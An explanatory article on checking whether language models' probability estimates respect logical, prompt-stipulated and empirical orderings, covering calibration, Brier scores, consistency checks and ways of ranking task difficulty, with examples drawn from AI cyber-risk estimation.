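# Testing whether a language model's probability estimates respect task difficulty and other orderings

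## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to respect an ordering?

Researchers ask language models to estimate the probability that they will solve a task, that another system will solve it, or that some event will happen. An ordering test checks whether two or more of these estimates are in the right order. For example, it might compare a model's 60% estimate of its chance of solving a task that takes human experts ten minutes with its 70% estimate for a task that takes the same experts ten hours.

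That looks backwards. A task that takes an expert ten hours usually has more steps and more places to go wrong, so a model should be less likely to succeed at it than at a shorter task. An ordering constraint requires one probability to be no higher than another, and a pair of estimates in the wrong order is a violation. Two equal estimates are a tie, which testers count separately. Here the constraint is based on human solve time, which serves as the difficulty measure, the quantity that ranks tasks from easy to hard.

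Still, the 60% and 70% estimates may not indicate a problem. A model may be better at ten hours of routine data conversion than at a ten-minute riddle. The estimates may also change when someone asks again. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, describe an election model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next, and they don't think this is a reason to discard the model. A ten-point gap between two single answers could also be noise. But first, one would need to know what the 60% and 70% are probabilities *of*, because that determines which order is correct.

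### What the probability is about

The model may be estimating the probability that it will answer a given question correctly, before any particular answer is proposed. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called this probability P(IK), for "I know", in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. To train models to estimate it, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds.

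*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that use tools to work through a long task in many steps. Its P(IS), "probability that I succeed", is the chance that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given the information available when someone asks for the estimate. In the paper's opening example, the estimate is 72% before any code exists and 92% once there is a finished patch to look at. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) separates confidence stated before an attempt from confidence stated after it. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that reason before answering, treating confidence stated before the reasoning as an estimate of whether the model will solve the problem, and confidence stated afterwards as an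 estimate of whether this particular answer is right. A model that has just found and checked a solution to the ten-hour task can reasonably give it 95%, whatever it gave the easier task in advance, so a fair comparison uses estimates made at the same stage of both tasks.

A model can also estimate another system's success. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) show a model the success rates of various AI agents on a set of security tasks and ask it to estimate the rate of an agent they left out. In this case, the relevant difficulty is how hard the tasks are for that agent.

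Self-assessment is less distinct from assessment of others than it sounds. Kadavath and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model trained on P(IK) might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" and nothing about itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate public features of a question, such as its subject, which any model can read from it, from private ones, such as whether this model's memory retrieval worked. A model that used only the public features would give itself and a similar model the same chances, but it might still rank tasks by difficulty rather well, so putting tasks in the right order doesn't require self-knowledge.

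The number may also concern an event in the world, such as an election result, a sports record or a successful cyberattack. With attacks, the direction of the constraint can flip. Lorenz and Fritz take a study that originally questioned human experts and rerun it with language models. Each expert saw a task from Cybench, a collection of security competition exercises, and had to assume that it was the hardest task an AI assistant could solve. The expert then estimated the chance that an attacker with that assistant would succeed. The study ranks the tasks by first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve each one. A harder task implies a more capable assistant, so the attacker's chance should rise with first solve time, or at least not fall. The 60% and 70% of the opening example would be in the right order if they were answers to this question, even though the tasks and solve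 times are the same.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask it how likely something is. The number it writes in reply is called a stated probability. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which shows the model a question and the model's own response and asks for a score from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". The researchers then divide the score by 100. A model that follows these labels could give numbers that are not quite probabilities, because someone completely unsure which of two answers is right should put each at 50%, not 0%.

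Another way bypasses what the model writes. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Kadavath and colleagues present a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability the model puts on the option for "True". They call the result P(True). Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, rescale it so that the two options add up to one:

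P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the model puts 0.54 on "True", 0.36 on "False" and 0.10 on other tokens, rescaling over "True" and "False" gives 0.60. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* uses the raw probability, which here would be 0.54. Either choice is valid, but using one for the easy task and the other for the hard task could make the model appear to violate the ordering when it doesn't.

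To measure sampled confidence, a tester asks the model the same question many times and calculates the share of answers that agree with a given answer. The model doesn't have to mention probability. Matta and colleagues draw 16 responses, use a language model to group those with the same meaning, and exclude refusals and incomplete answers. If two responses are refusals and seven of the other 14 match the given answer, the sampled confidence is 50%.

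Sampled confidence measures how often a model's answers agree, which can differ from how often they are right. A model that gives the same wrong answer sixteen times has a sampled confidence of 100% and a success rate of zero. Kadavath and colleagues give an example of the reverse, credited to Owain Evans, in which a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four but would hardly ever repeat itself. Sampled confidence also depends on how the model chooses its answer. If its evidence supports "yes" at 70% and it always gives its best guess, it answers "yes" every time and its sampled confidence is 100%. Matta and colleagues therefore list it as an assumption, usually an unstated one, that the spread of sampled answers matches the model's degree of belief.

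One model can thus give three different figures for the same question. Researchers disagree about which method is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) argues that the result can depend on how the methods are compared, even when the answers are identical. For an ordering test, this mainly means using one method for all the questions and reporting which one.

### Scores that need known outcomes

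The usual way to judge probabilities is to wait and see what happens. Three measures dominate, and they reward different things.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If a model assigns a 70% chance of success to each of ten tasks and solves seven, it is calibrated on them. If it solves four, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

To check calibration, researchers sort the estimates into bins and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of successes there. Matta and colleagues point out that this test can be easy to pass. A model that solves half of all tasks and answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it won't. Calibration also depends on which tasks are included. If the same model solves only one in ten of the ten-hour tasks, its 50% estimate is 40 points too high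 on those.

Discrimination is how well the estimates separate events that happen from events that do not. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Suppose a model gives 80% and 60% to two tasks it goes on to solve, and 70% and 20% to two it fails. The success has the higher estimate in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

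Halving all four estimates would not change the 0.75, however much it worsened the calibration. Discrimination is already a kind of ordering test. It compares the order of the estimates with the actual outcomes, whereas a difficulty test compares it with a measure of difficulty.

The Brier score takes account of both qualities. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts, and in its usual present-day form it is the average squared distance between estimate and outcome:

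Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the estimate for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the four tasks above, the squared distances are 0.04, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, which average to about 0.18. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. His worry was that forecasters play the scoring system instead of reporting what they expect. The squared distance removes the temptation. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster writes p, the expected score is

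q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the forecaster can do nothing about the second term. The first is smallest when p equals q, so an honest estimate is also the best move.

All of these measures require outcomes. Calibration uses the number of successes, the AUROC separates events that happened from those that did not, and the Brier score subtracts oᵢ. For the pair at 60% and 70%, none of them can be computed until the model attempts both tasks. Even then, one attempt at each would provide very little evidence, since any combination of success and failure is compatible with both estimates.

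### Checking without outcomes

Often there is no outcome to check a prediction against. The outcome may be too far off, as with the forecasts resolving in 2028 for which Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks. Sometimes a decision based on the prediction prevents the outcome. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of predicting that a suspect will reoffend, which nobody can verify if the suspect is in jail.

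Risk estimates have a deeper problem, which is that nobody can measure the true rate directly. Lorenz and Fritz describe the probability that an attacker with specified abilities succeeds against a defended target as a conditional rate over a set of assumptions. One successful attack is compatible with both a rate of 5% and a rate of 90%. Measuring the rate would require repeating the attack many times under the same conditions, which nobody can do on real victims.

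We can still compare the estimates with each other. Fluri and colleagues describe finding questions whose true answers must stand in some relation, even though nobody knows the answers, and checking whether the model's answers stand in that relation too. In their example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament without doing so. If the model answers 40%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

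A little algebra gets more out of this. Write a for the estimate of winning and b for the estimate of surviving the group stage, and let p and q be the true probabilities, with p no higher than q. Then

a − b = (a − p) + (p − q) + (q − b) ≤ |a − p| + |b − q|

because p − q is never positive. The two errors together come to at least the size of the reversal, which is ten points here, and the argument uses no outcome at all. Software engineers use the same trick under the name of metamorphic testing: when they do not know the correct output of a program, they run it several times on related inputs and check whether the outputs fit together.

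Lorenz and Fritz build their evaluation of risk estimates on a broader version of this idea. They cannot check whether an estimate is correct, so they check whether it fails a test that any reliable estimator must pass. Their conditions include calibration on similar tasks with known outcomes, and estimates that move in the appropriate direction when relevant evidence comes in. An ordering test fits under the second condition because it checks which way the estimate moves given evidence such as a longer solve time or a more capable assistant. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for reliability. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question never violates an ordering, because all its estimates are tied.

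The World Cup argument only partly applies to the ten-minute and ten-hour tasks. Fluri and colleagues mainly test constraints that always hold, so that every violation they find is a real error, and they accept that they will find fewer violations. But no rule of logic makes the ten-hour task harder for a model. Its true chances of success might be 60% on the ten-minute task and 70% on the ten-hour task, in which case the suspicious pair of estimates would be correct. How much a reversal counts against a model therefore depends on what guarantees the order.

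## Which orderings must hold, and which are only expected?

The order between two probabilities can rest on logic, on assumptions in the prompt, or only on what usually happens. A logical ordering holds because one event cannot happen without a second, so the first cannot be more probable than the second. A stipulated ordering follows from premises in the prompt, as long as everything else stays the same. An empirical ordering comes from data, such as a record of models failing more often at tasks that take people longer. The boundaries between these types are not always clear, and at least one published test treats an ordering as logical when it isn't.

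### Orderings that follow from logic

Suppose event A lies inside event B, meaning that B happens whenever A does. Split B into two parts that cannot both occur: A itself, and B without A. The probabilities of events that exclude each other add up, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A) ≥ P(A)

because no probability is negative. This is the containment rule. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, list it among the basic consequences of Kolmogorov's axioms, the standard foundation of probability theory.

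Anyone who breaks the rule and bets accordingly can be made to lose money. The model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage would, at those odds, trade a bet that pays $1 for 50 cents in the first case and 40 cents in the second. A trader can sell it the bet on winning and buy the bet on the group stage, keeping the ten-cent difference. If Argentina wins the tournament, the trader pays out a dollar and collects a dollar. If Argentina goes out after the group stage but before winning, the trader only collects a dollar. If it goes out in the group stage, neither bet pays. The trader therefore makes at least ten cents whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues use the profit that such a trader can guarantee as a measure of inconsistency.

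The ordering requirement still applies when the model answers the two questions in separate conversations. Matta and colleagues compare this to asking someone how likely rain is on one occasion, and how likely rain *and* cold are on another. The second answer still shouldn't be higher than the first.

Most logical orderings in use are applications of this one rule. The simplest compares a conjunction with its parts. One of the question sets from Paleka and colleagues asks whether, before 2028, the United States will pass a law on AI in energy management, whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, and whether both will happen. The probability of both can't exceed the lower of the two separate probabilities, and the probability of at least one can't be less than the higher. The probability of both also has a minimum. If the separate probabilities are 80% and 70%, the chances of each event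 not happening are 20% and 30%, so the chance that at least one doesn't happen is at most 50%. That leaves at least a 50% chance that both happen.

A task's chance of success also can't exceed that of any step it requires. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) break cyberattacks into steps and assume that the attack fails if any step fails. They ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, then multiply these chances. With three steps at 80%, 50% and 90%, the attack succeeds 36% of the time. The product can't exceed any of its factors because none of them is above one.

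If a step is necessary to an attack, the estimate for the whole attack must not exceed the estimate for that step. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may use a step that improves the odds without being strictly needed. The attack can then succeed without the step, so the estimate for the whole can be higher than the estimate for the step without being inconsistent.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between alternative routes through a stage that an attacker can try together and routes where picking one rules out the rest. Suppose one route works 60% of the time and another 20%. An attacker who can try both, with independent results, succeeds 68% of the time. An attacker who has to pick one, and picks each equally often, succeeds 40% of the time. So "the stage is at least as likely to succeed as its best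 route" is a logical ordering when the attacker can try both routes, but it is false when the attacker has to pick one in this way.

Orderings by deadline or threshold are easier to classify. A crewed landing on Mars before 2030 is also a landing before 2035, so the earlier deadline can't have the higher probability. This rule applies to "before" but not to "during", since a landing during 2029 rules out a first landing during 2034. Similarly, annual space industry revenue above $1 trillion is also above $800 billion, so the higher threshold must have a lower or equal probability.

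A model's chance of solving a task on its first attempt can't exceed its chance of solving it at least once in five, because the first attempt is one of the five. This holds only if the first attempt is made under the same conditions in both estimates. A model that knows it has five tries may take more risks on the first, and a single careful try could then have a better chance of success than five reckless ones. The direction of the ordering also depends on the wording, because solving the task on *all* five attempts can't be more likely than solving it on the first.

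### When more information lowers confidence

A question is expected to get easier when someone supplies part of the answer, but logic does not guarantee this. Matta and colleagues test models on questions with two parts. A question of this kind would be "Where was the director of this film born?", which requires finding the director's name and then the director's birthplace. They compare a model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second part once the prompt supplies the first answer. They describe the second part as "strictly easier by construction" and count any drop in confidence as a violation of the containment rule.

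Suppose a model is asked where a film's director was born. It assigns 90% probability to the director being X and 10% to Y. X was born in Paris and Y was not, and the model assigns 100% probability to both facts, so it answers "Paris" with 90% confidence. If the prompt then correctly states that the director is Y, the model answers "Lyon" with 50% confidence, because it assigns only 50% probability to Y having been born there.

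The model's confidence has fallen by 40 points, but this is not an error. A person with the same beliefs would reason the same way, and no trader could guarantee a profit by betting against those beliefs.

The containment argument fails because the model gives a different answer to each question. The rule applies only if "Lyon" is right about Y in every possibility in which "Paris" is right about the film. But if X directed the film, "Paris" is the correct answer to the full question, while Y may or may not have been born in Lyon. The mistake is easy to make because the two questions have the same correct answer in the real world, but the model's confidence also accounts for the possibility that X directed the film.

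Something weaker is true. A coherent model can't *expect* its confidence to fall when it learns something. Write P(y) for the probability the model gives to answer y before it learns anything, and let a be its best answer, so that its confidence is c = P(a). Learning a fact e changes the probabilities to P(y | e), and the new confidence c(e) is the largest of these. The largest is at least as big as the one for the old answer:

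c(e) ≥ P(a | e)

Multiply each side by P(e), the probability the model gave to learning e, and add up over all the facts it might learn:

Σ P(e) c(e) ≥ Σ P(e) P(a | e) = P(a) = c

The second sum equals P(a) by a standard identity, which Paleka and colleagues also use as a consistency check. Under this identity, a probability today must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after learning the evidence. So confidence stays level or rises on average, though it may fall for a particular e. In the film example, the model assigns a 90% probability to hearing "X", which would raise its confidence to 1, and a 10% probability to hearing "Y", which would lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, above the original 0.90.

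The average here uses the model's own probabilities. If a tester asks a hundred questions like this one, and the model's 90% favourite is the director in only half of them, average confidence after the reveal is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is lower than before. This would show that the model is overconfident about directors, but its beliefs could still be coherent. A fall in confidence on such a test is therefore ambiguous, even over many questions, unless the tester also checks how often the model was right about the first part.

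### Orderings that follow from the prompt

Risk estimates mostly involve stipulated orderings. One check that Murray and colleagues describe in the methodology paper is to vary the attacker's skill or the strength of the defence in a scenario and see whether the estimated chance of a successful attack changes as it should, rising with the attacker's skill and falling with the strength of the defence.

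Logic alone doesn't require either. A skilled gang may go after harder targets than an amateur does, or attract more attention from the police. The prompt therefore has to fix the target, the number of attempts and anything else that might change along with skill. Even then, one needs the premise that skill never hurts. Imagine running the attack twice under identical circumstances, once with each attacker. If the skilled attacker succeeds in every set of circumstances in which the amateur does, then the amateur's success lies inside the skilled attacker's success, and the containment rule applies. So a stipulated ordering amounts to a logical ordering with an additional premise. (The premise is stronger than it needs to be. It is enough if the circumstances where skill helps are at least as likely as those where it hurts.)

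For the defender, the premise is that a stronger defence never lets in an attack that the weaker one would stop. Real security software sometimes has flaws of its own, so a careful prompt would define the stronger defence as one that stops everything the weaker one stops, and possibly more.

In the third case, the prompt names the hardest task that the attacker's AI can solve. Murray and colleagues define "hardest" to mean that the AI solves this task more than nine times in ten, solves easier tasks as well, and fails or makes mistakes on most attempts at anything harder. An AI whose limit is a ten-hour task can therefore do everything an AI with a ten-minute limit can do, and more, so the direction reverses and estimates should rise with solve time. Uplift should follow the same order, because it is measured relative to an attacker without useful AI, and that baseline is the same in both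 cases. Murray and colleagues conclude that uplift "should never be lower" for the harder task.

That "never" holds only if added capability doesn't hinder its user, and some estimates seem inconsistent with that premise. In two of the nine attack scenarios, the estimates from language models implied less expected harm with the AI of the time than with no useful AI. The models' written rationales were that current tools would create "operational friction" and could mislead the attackers. Part of the drop came from the models giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. Still, AI could hinder an attacker, who loses nothing by ignoring bad advice they recognize but could fail by following bad advice that looks right. A tester who wants to exclude this possibility can state in the prompt that the attacker uses the AI only where it helps.

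The ordering also depends on a second premise, that the estimator shares the ranking behind the phrase "all tasks up to this one". Murray and colleagues suggest that their language models may sometimes have estimated less uplift for a harder task because they judged difficulty more accurately than the official ranking did. If a model ranks the supposedly harder task as easier, it will assume a weaker AI and give a lower estimate, which is consistent with the prompt as the model understood it. Another of their suggestions is that the models focused on how relevant the named task was to the attack step. That would be a failure to use the prompt's premise that the AI solves every task up to the named one, since an AI that solves the harder, less relevant task would then also solve the easier one. A prompt that lists every task the AI can solve would help separate these explanations, because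 adding a task to the list describes a more capable AI regardless of how the tasks are ranked.

### Orderings that come from data

The order of the ten-minute and ten-hour tasks is an empirical expectation, because human solve time predicts a model's success only on average. Murray and colleagues say that first solve time is generally considered a reasonable stand-in for difficulty, but they expect it to be noisy. Some tasks take long because they are tedious or repetitive, without being technically hard. First solve time is also the fastest team's time, not a typical team's.

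Suppose a model's true chances of success are 95%, 80% and 40% on three short tasks, and 60%, 20% and 10% on three long ones. The averages are about 72% and 30%, so the expected pattern is strong. But in one of the nine pairings of a short task with a long one, the long task is easier for this model (60% against 40%). Perfectly accurate estimates would "violate" the ordering in that pair, while estimates that strictly followed solve time would have no violations but would be wrong about which of those two tasks is easier for the model.

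A test of an empirical ordering should therefore allow some violations. How many to expect depends on how closely the difficulty measure tracks what is hard for this particular model, and on what the model sees. If the prompt gives only the two solve times, the model has no basis for departing from the average trend, and giving the longer task a higher probability of success is probably a mistake. If the model can read the tasks, it may have a good reason to expect an exception. Averaged over many tasks, its estimates should still fall as solve times rise.

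### Should equal estimates pass?

All the orderings above allow equality, but Freedman and Toni require the more general of two claims to get a *strictly* higher probability. They wrote 517 claims with the help of a language model and paired each with a more specific and a more general version. They concede that equal probabilities are possible in theory, but argue that the claims in their dataset always differ by something with a non-zero chance of being true. For example, one original claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and its more general version also covers, roughly, the case where the averages are the same.

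That is correct, but a non-zero amount can be very small. Two population averages will hardly ever match exactly, so a model that takes the claim literally and answers in whole percentages could reasonably round both versions to the same number, which a strict test would mark wrong.

Equal estimates can be correct under a stipulated ordering. If an attack depends on persuading an employee to open an email, an AI that solves harder cryptography puzzles may add nothing to the attacker's chances. Murray and colleagues concede that their task collections have little direct relevance to this sort of manipulation. One of their human experts gave identical estimates at every level of AI capability for one part of the attack. Those estimates broke the general pattern but are compatible with the premise that greater capability never hinders the attacker.

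Weak inequalities are therefore the safer default, but they miss some errors. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of surviving the group stage and a 50% chance of winning the World Cup passes the weak test, yet by the containment formula it assigns zero probability to Argentina surviving the group and then losing. That is a good reason to count ties separately.

### What a violation refutes

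Even with a logical ordering, a violation has more than one possible explanation. Matta and colleagues point out that it shows either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the method of measuring them is unfaithful, or both. A model could have coherent beliefs and still write down numbers that don't reflect them. With a stipulated ordering, the model may also have rejected or misread a premise, and with an empirical one, the expected order may be wrong for that pair. The table below assumes the gap between the estimates is too large for random variation in the answers to explain. In each row, the first probability should be no higher than the second.

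| Constraint | Premise | What a violation refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Both events ≤ either one | None beyond logic | Coherent beliefs together with faithful measurement |
| Whole task ≤ each step | The task cannot succeed without the step | The same, if the step really is necessary |
| Earlier deadline ≤ later deadline | Same event, with "before" in both questions | Coherent beliefs together with faithful measurement |
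| Higher threshold ≤ lower threshold | Same quantity and same date | Coherent beliefs together with faithful measurement |
| First attempt ≤ at least one of several | The first attempt goes the same way in both cases | The same, if knowing about the extra tries changes nothing |
| Less skilled attacker ≤ more skilled attacker | Same target and effort; skill never hurts | Coherence, faithful measurement and acceptance of the premise, taken together |
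| Attack on stronger defence ≤ attack on weaker defence | Same attacker; added defence never opens a way in | Coherence, faithful measurement and acceptance of the premise, taken together |
| Attacker whose AI solves tasks up to an easier one ≤ up to a harder one | Both sides use the same ranking; added capability never hinders its user | Coherence, faithful measurement and acceptance of both premises, taken together |
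| Model's own success on a longer task ≤ on a shorter task | Human solve time predicts this model's success | Nothing, for a single pair; over many pairs, either the estimates or the difficulty measure |
| Confidence before learning a fact ≤ confidence after | Holds only on average, over what the model expects to learn | Nothing, in a single case; over many cases, either coherence, faithful measurement or the accuracy of the model's expectations |

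## How do you establish that one task is harder than another?

An empirical ordering is only as reliable as the difficulty measure behind it. The best measure is the tested model's own success rate on each task, because that is what the model is estimating. But testers often use ordering tests because they don't have those rates, so they instead rank tasks by how long people take, how often people or other models fail, or how hard a language model rates the task. These substitutes can rank the same tasks differently.

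### Human solve time

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) grades 40 tasks from four security competitions by first solve time, which is how long the first team took to solve each task. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a factor of almost 750. They come from real competitions, so the grading doesn't rely on guesses about difficulty.

First solve time measures only the fastest team, though, which can be much faster than a typical team. *Cybench* has no times for slower teams, but *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives solve times by skill level for other competition tasks. On one of them, CorpoFeed, experts took 37 minutes on average and beginners took three hours.

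Ranking tasks by first solve time can give a different order from ranking them by a typical team's time, because the ratio between the two times varies from task to task. Suppose one task depends on an obscure trick. The one team that knows it finishes in ten minutes, and every other team needs a day. A routine task takes every team an hour. First solve time ranks the trick task as easier, although almost every team found it harder.

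A task can also look easier just because more teams tried it. Zhang and colleagues list 4,493 teams for the largest of their four competitions and 831 for one of the smaller ones. Even on the same task, the fastest of 4,493 teams will tend to beat the fastest of 831. Comparing tasks from the same competition avoids this problem.

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, points out that competitors usually work in teams and may take on tasks in parallel or one after another. If the clock starts when the competition opens, an easy task that every team leaves until last will get a long solve time. Peters used Cybench's first solve times as anchors when estimating solve times for other security tasks, and acknowledges that this may have made those estimates too short. Mixing first solve times with typical solve times from another source would be risky in an ordering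 test, because the tasks with first solve times would look easier than they are.

Tedious tasks have the opposite problem. A person who checks 600 records at half a minute each needs five hours, even if no record is difficult, but a model might write a short program that checks them all. Solve time grows with every step, whereas a model's chance of success depends more on whether it can do the hardest step and avoid mistakes on the rest.

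### Failure rates and item response theory

Solve times also leave out people who gave up. A failure rate, the share of people who tried a task and didn't solve it, includes them. But the rate depends on who tried. A problem that 40% of olympiad finalists fail is probably harder than one that 60% of ordinary pupils fail.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the tasks together. In its one-parameter form, the probability that solver j succeeds at task i is

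P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the solver's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. A solver succeeds 50% of the time when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. A fitting program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the observed successes and failures. Only the difference between θⱼ and bᵢ affects the probability, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

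The solvers can be AI models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fits a version of this formula to results from several benchmarks, which cover only 51% of the model-task combinations. Plain failure rates would be misleading here, because a task that only strong models had attempted would look too easy.

Their version adds a second parameter, discrimination (aᵢ), which measures how sharply a task separates strong solvers from weak ones. Discrimination multiplies the difference between the solver's ability and the task's difficulty, giving aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ) in the exponent. If every task has the same discrimination, the formula reduces to the one-parameter form.

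This matters for ordering tests because when two tasks have unequal discrimination, which one is harder may depend on the model's ability. Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and task B has difficulty −0.5 and discrimination 0.5. A has the higher difficulty parameter, and it is harder for a weak model with ability −1, which succeeds 12% of the time on A and 44% on B. But a strong model with ability 1 succeeds 88% of the time on A and only 68% on B. Under the one-parameter form, a task with higher bᵢ is harder for every model. A tester who ranks tasks by a two-parameter fit should therefore compare the predicted success rates at the tested model's ability instead of the difficulty parameters alone.

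### How often models fail

A simpler approach is to give each task to a set of models and count the failures. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define the difficulty of problem p for a set of models M as

D(p) = (number of models in M that fail p) / (number of models in M)

The study measures a problem's difficulty as the fraction of its eight models that fail it, so a problem that six models fail has a difficulty of 0.75. With only nine possible values, many of the 500 problems in each dataset must be tied. When the study compares one model's confidence with difficulty, it calculates the failure rate from the other models only, so that the model's own failures don't affect the ranking.

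The tested model's own success rate is a better measure of difficulty for an ordering test. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) estimate this rate by having a model answer the same question repeatedly and taking the share of correct answers. They used 50 attempts per question for smaller models but only five for a larger, more expensive one. If a model's true success rates on two tasks are 60% and 40%, five attempts at each will put the tasks in the wrong order about 17% of the time and tie them another 20%. With 50 attempts at each, the order will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

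The success rate also changes with the conditions. A model may usually fail a task in one attempt but succeed at least once in ten, or it may fail until it gets more time to reason. A tester who has the tested model's own success rates can also score its estimates against them directly. In an ordering test, these rates are therefore mainly useful for checking, on a sample of tasks, a ranking that is easier to obtain.

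### Asking a language model for the ranking

The easiest way to rank tasks is to have a language model read them and judge their difficulty. In one prompt, Bao and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 ("trivial") to 5 (competition or olympiad level). Liu and colleagues asked two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, how long each task would take a human expert. On Cybench, the estimates were too long but broadly in the right order, and an ordering test needs only the order. On a set of software repair tasks, the estimates bunched together and did not separate the longer tasks well.

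Murray and colleagues needed a ranking for BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. It has no solve times, and the size of the reward didn't track difficulty well. So they had a language model produce four rankings, by

- giving each task a difficulty score,
- estimating how long each task would take a human,
- repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task and removing it,
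- repeatedly picking the hardest remaining task and removing it.

They merged the four lists by Borda count, a voting method that gives each task points for its position in each list and adds up the points. In the example below, the easiest of three tasks gets 0 points, the middle one gets 1 and the hardest gets 2.

| Ranking | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
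| Estimated human time | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Easiest picked first | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hardest picked first | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The merged order is A, B, C, from easiest to hardest, even though two of the four lists order the tasks differently. Borda count uses only positions, so a task gets one more point than the task ranked just below it in difficulty, whether it is slightly harder or far harder.

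Merging the lists removes mistakes that differ between them but not mistakes they share, and four lists made by a language model from the same descriptions probably share quite a few. An outside check is therefore important. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to rank some of the tasks and compared the two orders. In their methodology paper, which describes the procedure without the time estimates, they suggest measuring agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and report a high correlation with expert rankings. This is reassuring evidence that the model and the experts judge difficulty alike, but both could be wrong about which tasks AI systems fail. In the same paper, Murray and colleagues define difficulty as the success rate across a representative sample of models.

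The test is circular if the language model being tested also ranks the tasks. Suppose a model overrates the difficulty of any task with a long description. It ranks those tasks as hard, gives itself a low chance of solving them, and passes the test, even if it would solve them more often than the others. Passing shows only that the model's probabilities agree with its own ranking, though failing would still expose a mismatch between the two. Having a different model rank the tasks helps, but less so if both models learned the same biases from similar training data.

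### How far the measures agree

Rank correlation is the usual way to compare two difficulty measures. It is 1 if they put all the tasks in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Bao and colleagues compared the failure rates of their eight models with difficulty for humans on two sets of mathematics problems. The correlation was 0.354 on HARP, with a 95% interval of 0.282 to 0.430. On E2H-AMC, which draws on the American Mathematics Competitions, it was 0.535, with an interval of 0.467 to 0.598.

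These correlations are fairly weak for measures that are supposed to substitute for each other. If the data were bell-shaped and had no ties, the two measures would put about 62% of pairs in the same order in one case and 69% in the other, compared with 50% by guessing.

Agreement between human and model difficulty may also fall as models get more time to reason. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained simple predictors on the internal activity of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, to estimate how often it would solve each E2H-AMC problem. The correlation between this predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the high one. These figures use predicted success, and the predictors became less accurate at higher settings, which could account for some of the fall. But it makes sense that a model that has learned to solve many of the problems people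 find hard would fail on different problems than people do.

Solve times do better on some tasks. Liu and colleagues used tasks with human times collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that difficulty estimated from model results explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (a correlation of 0.90). On Cybench, the figure for first solve time was 45% (a correlation of 0.67), even after they left out tasks that no model had solved. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which tests a coding model on Cybench, also cautions that the benchmark's difficulty labels "do not always reflect AI model performance".

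### The cap set by an imperfect ranking

An imperfect difficulty ranking limits how well any model can do on the test, because even accurate estimates will violate it for some pairs. If the ranking puts 80% of task pairs in the right order for the tested model, perfect estimates will violate it for the other 20%.

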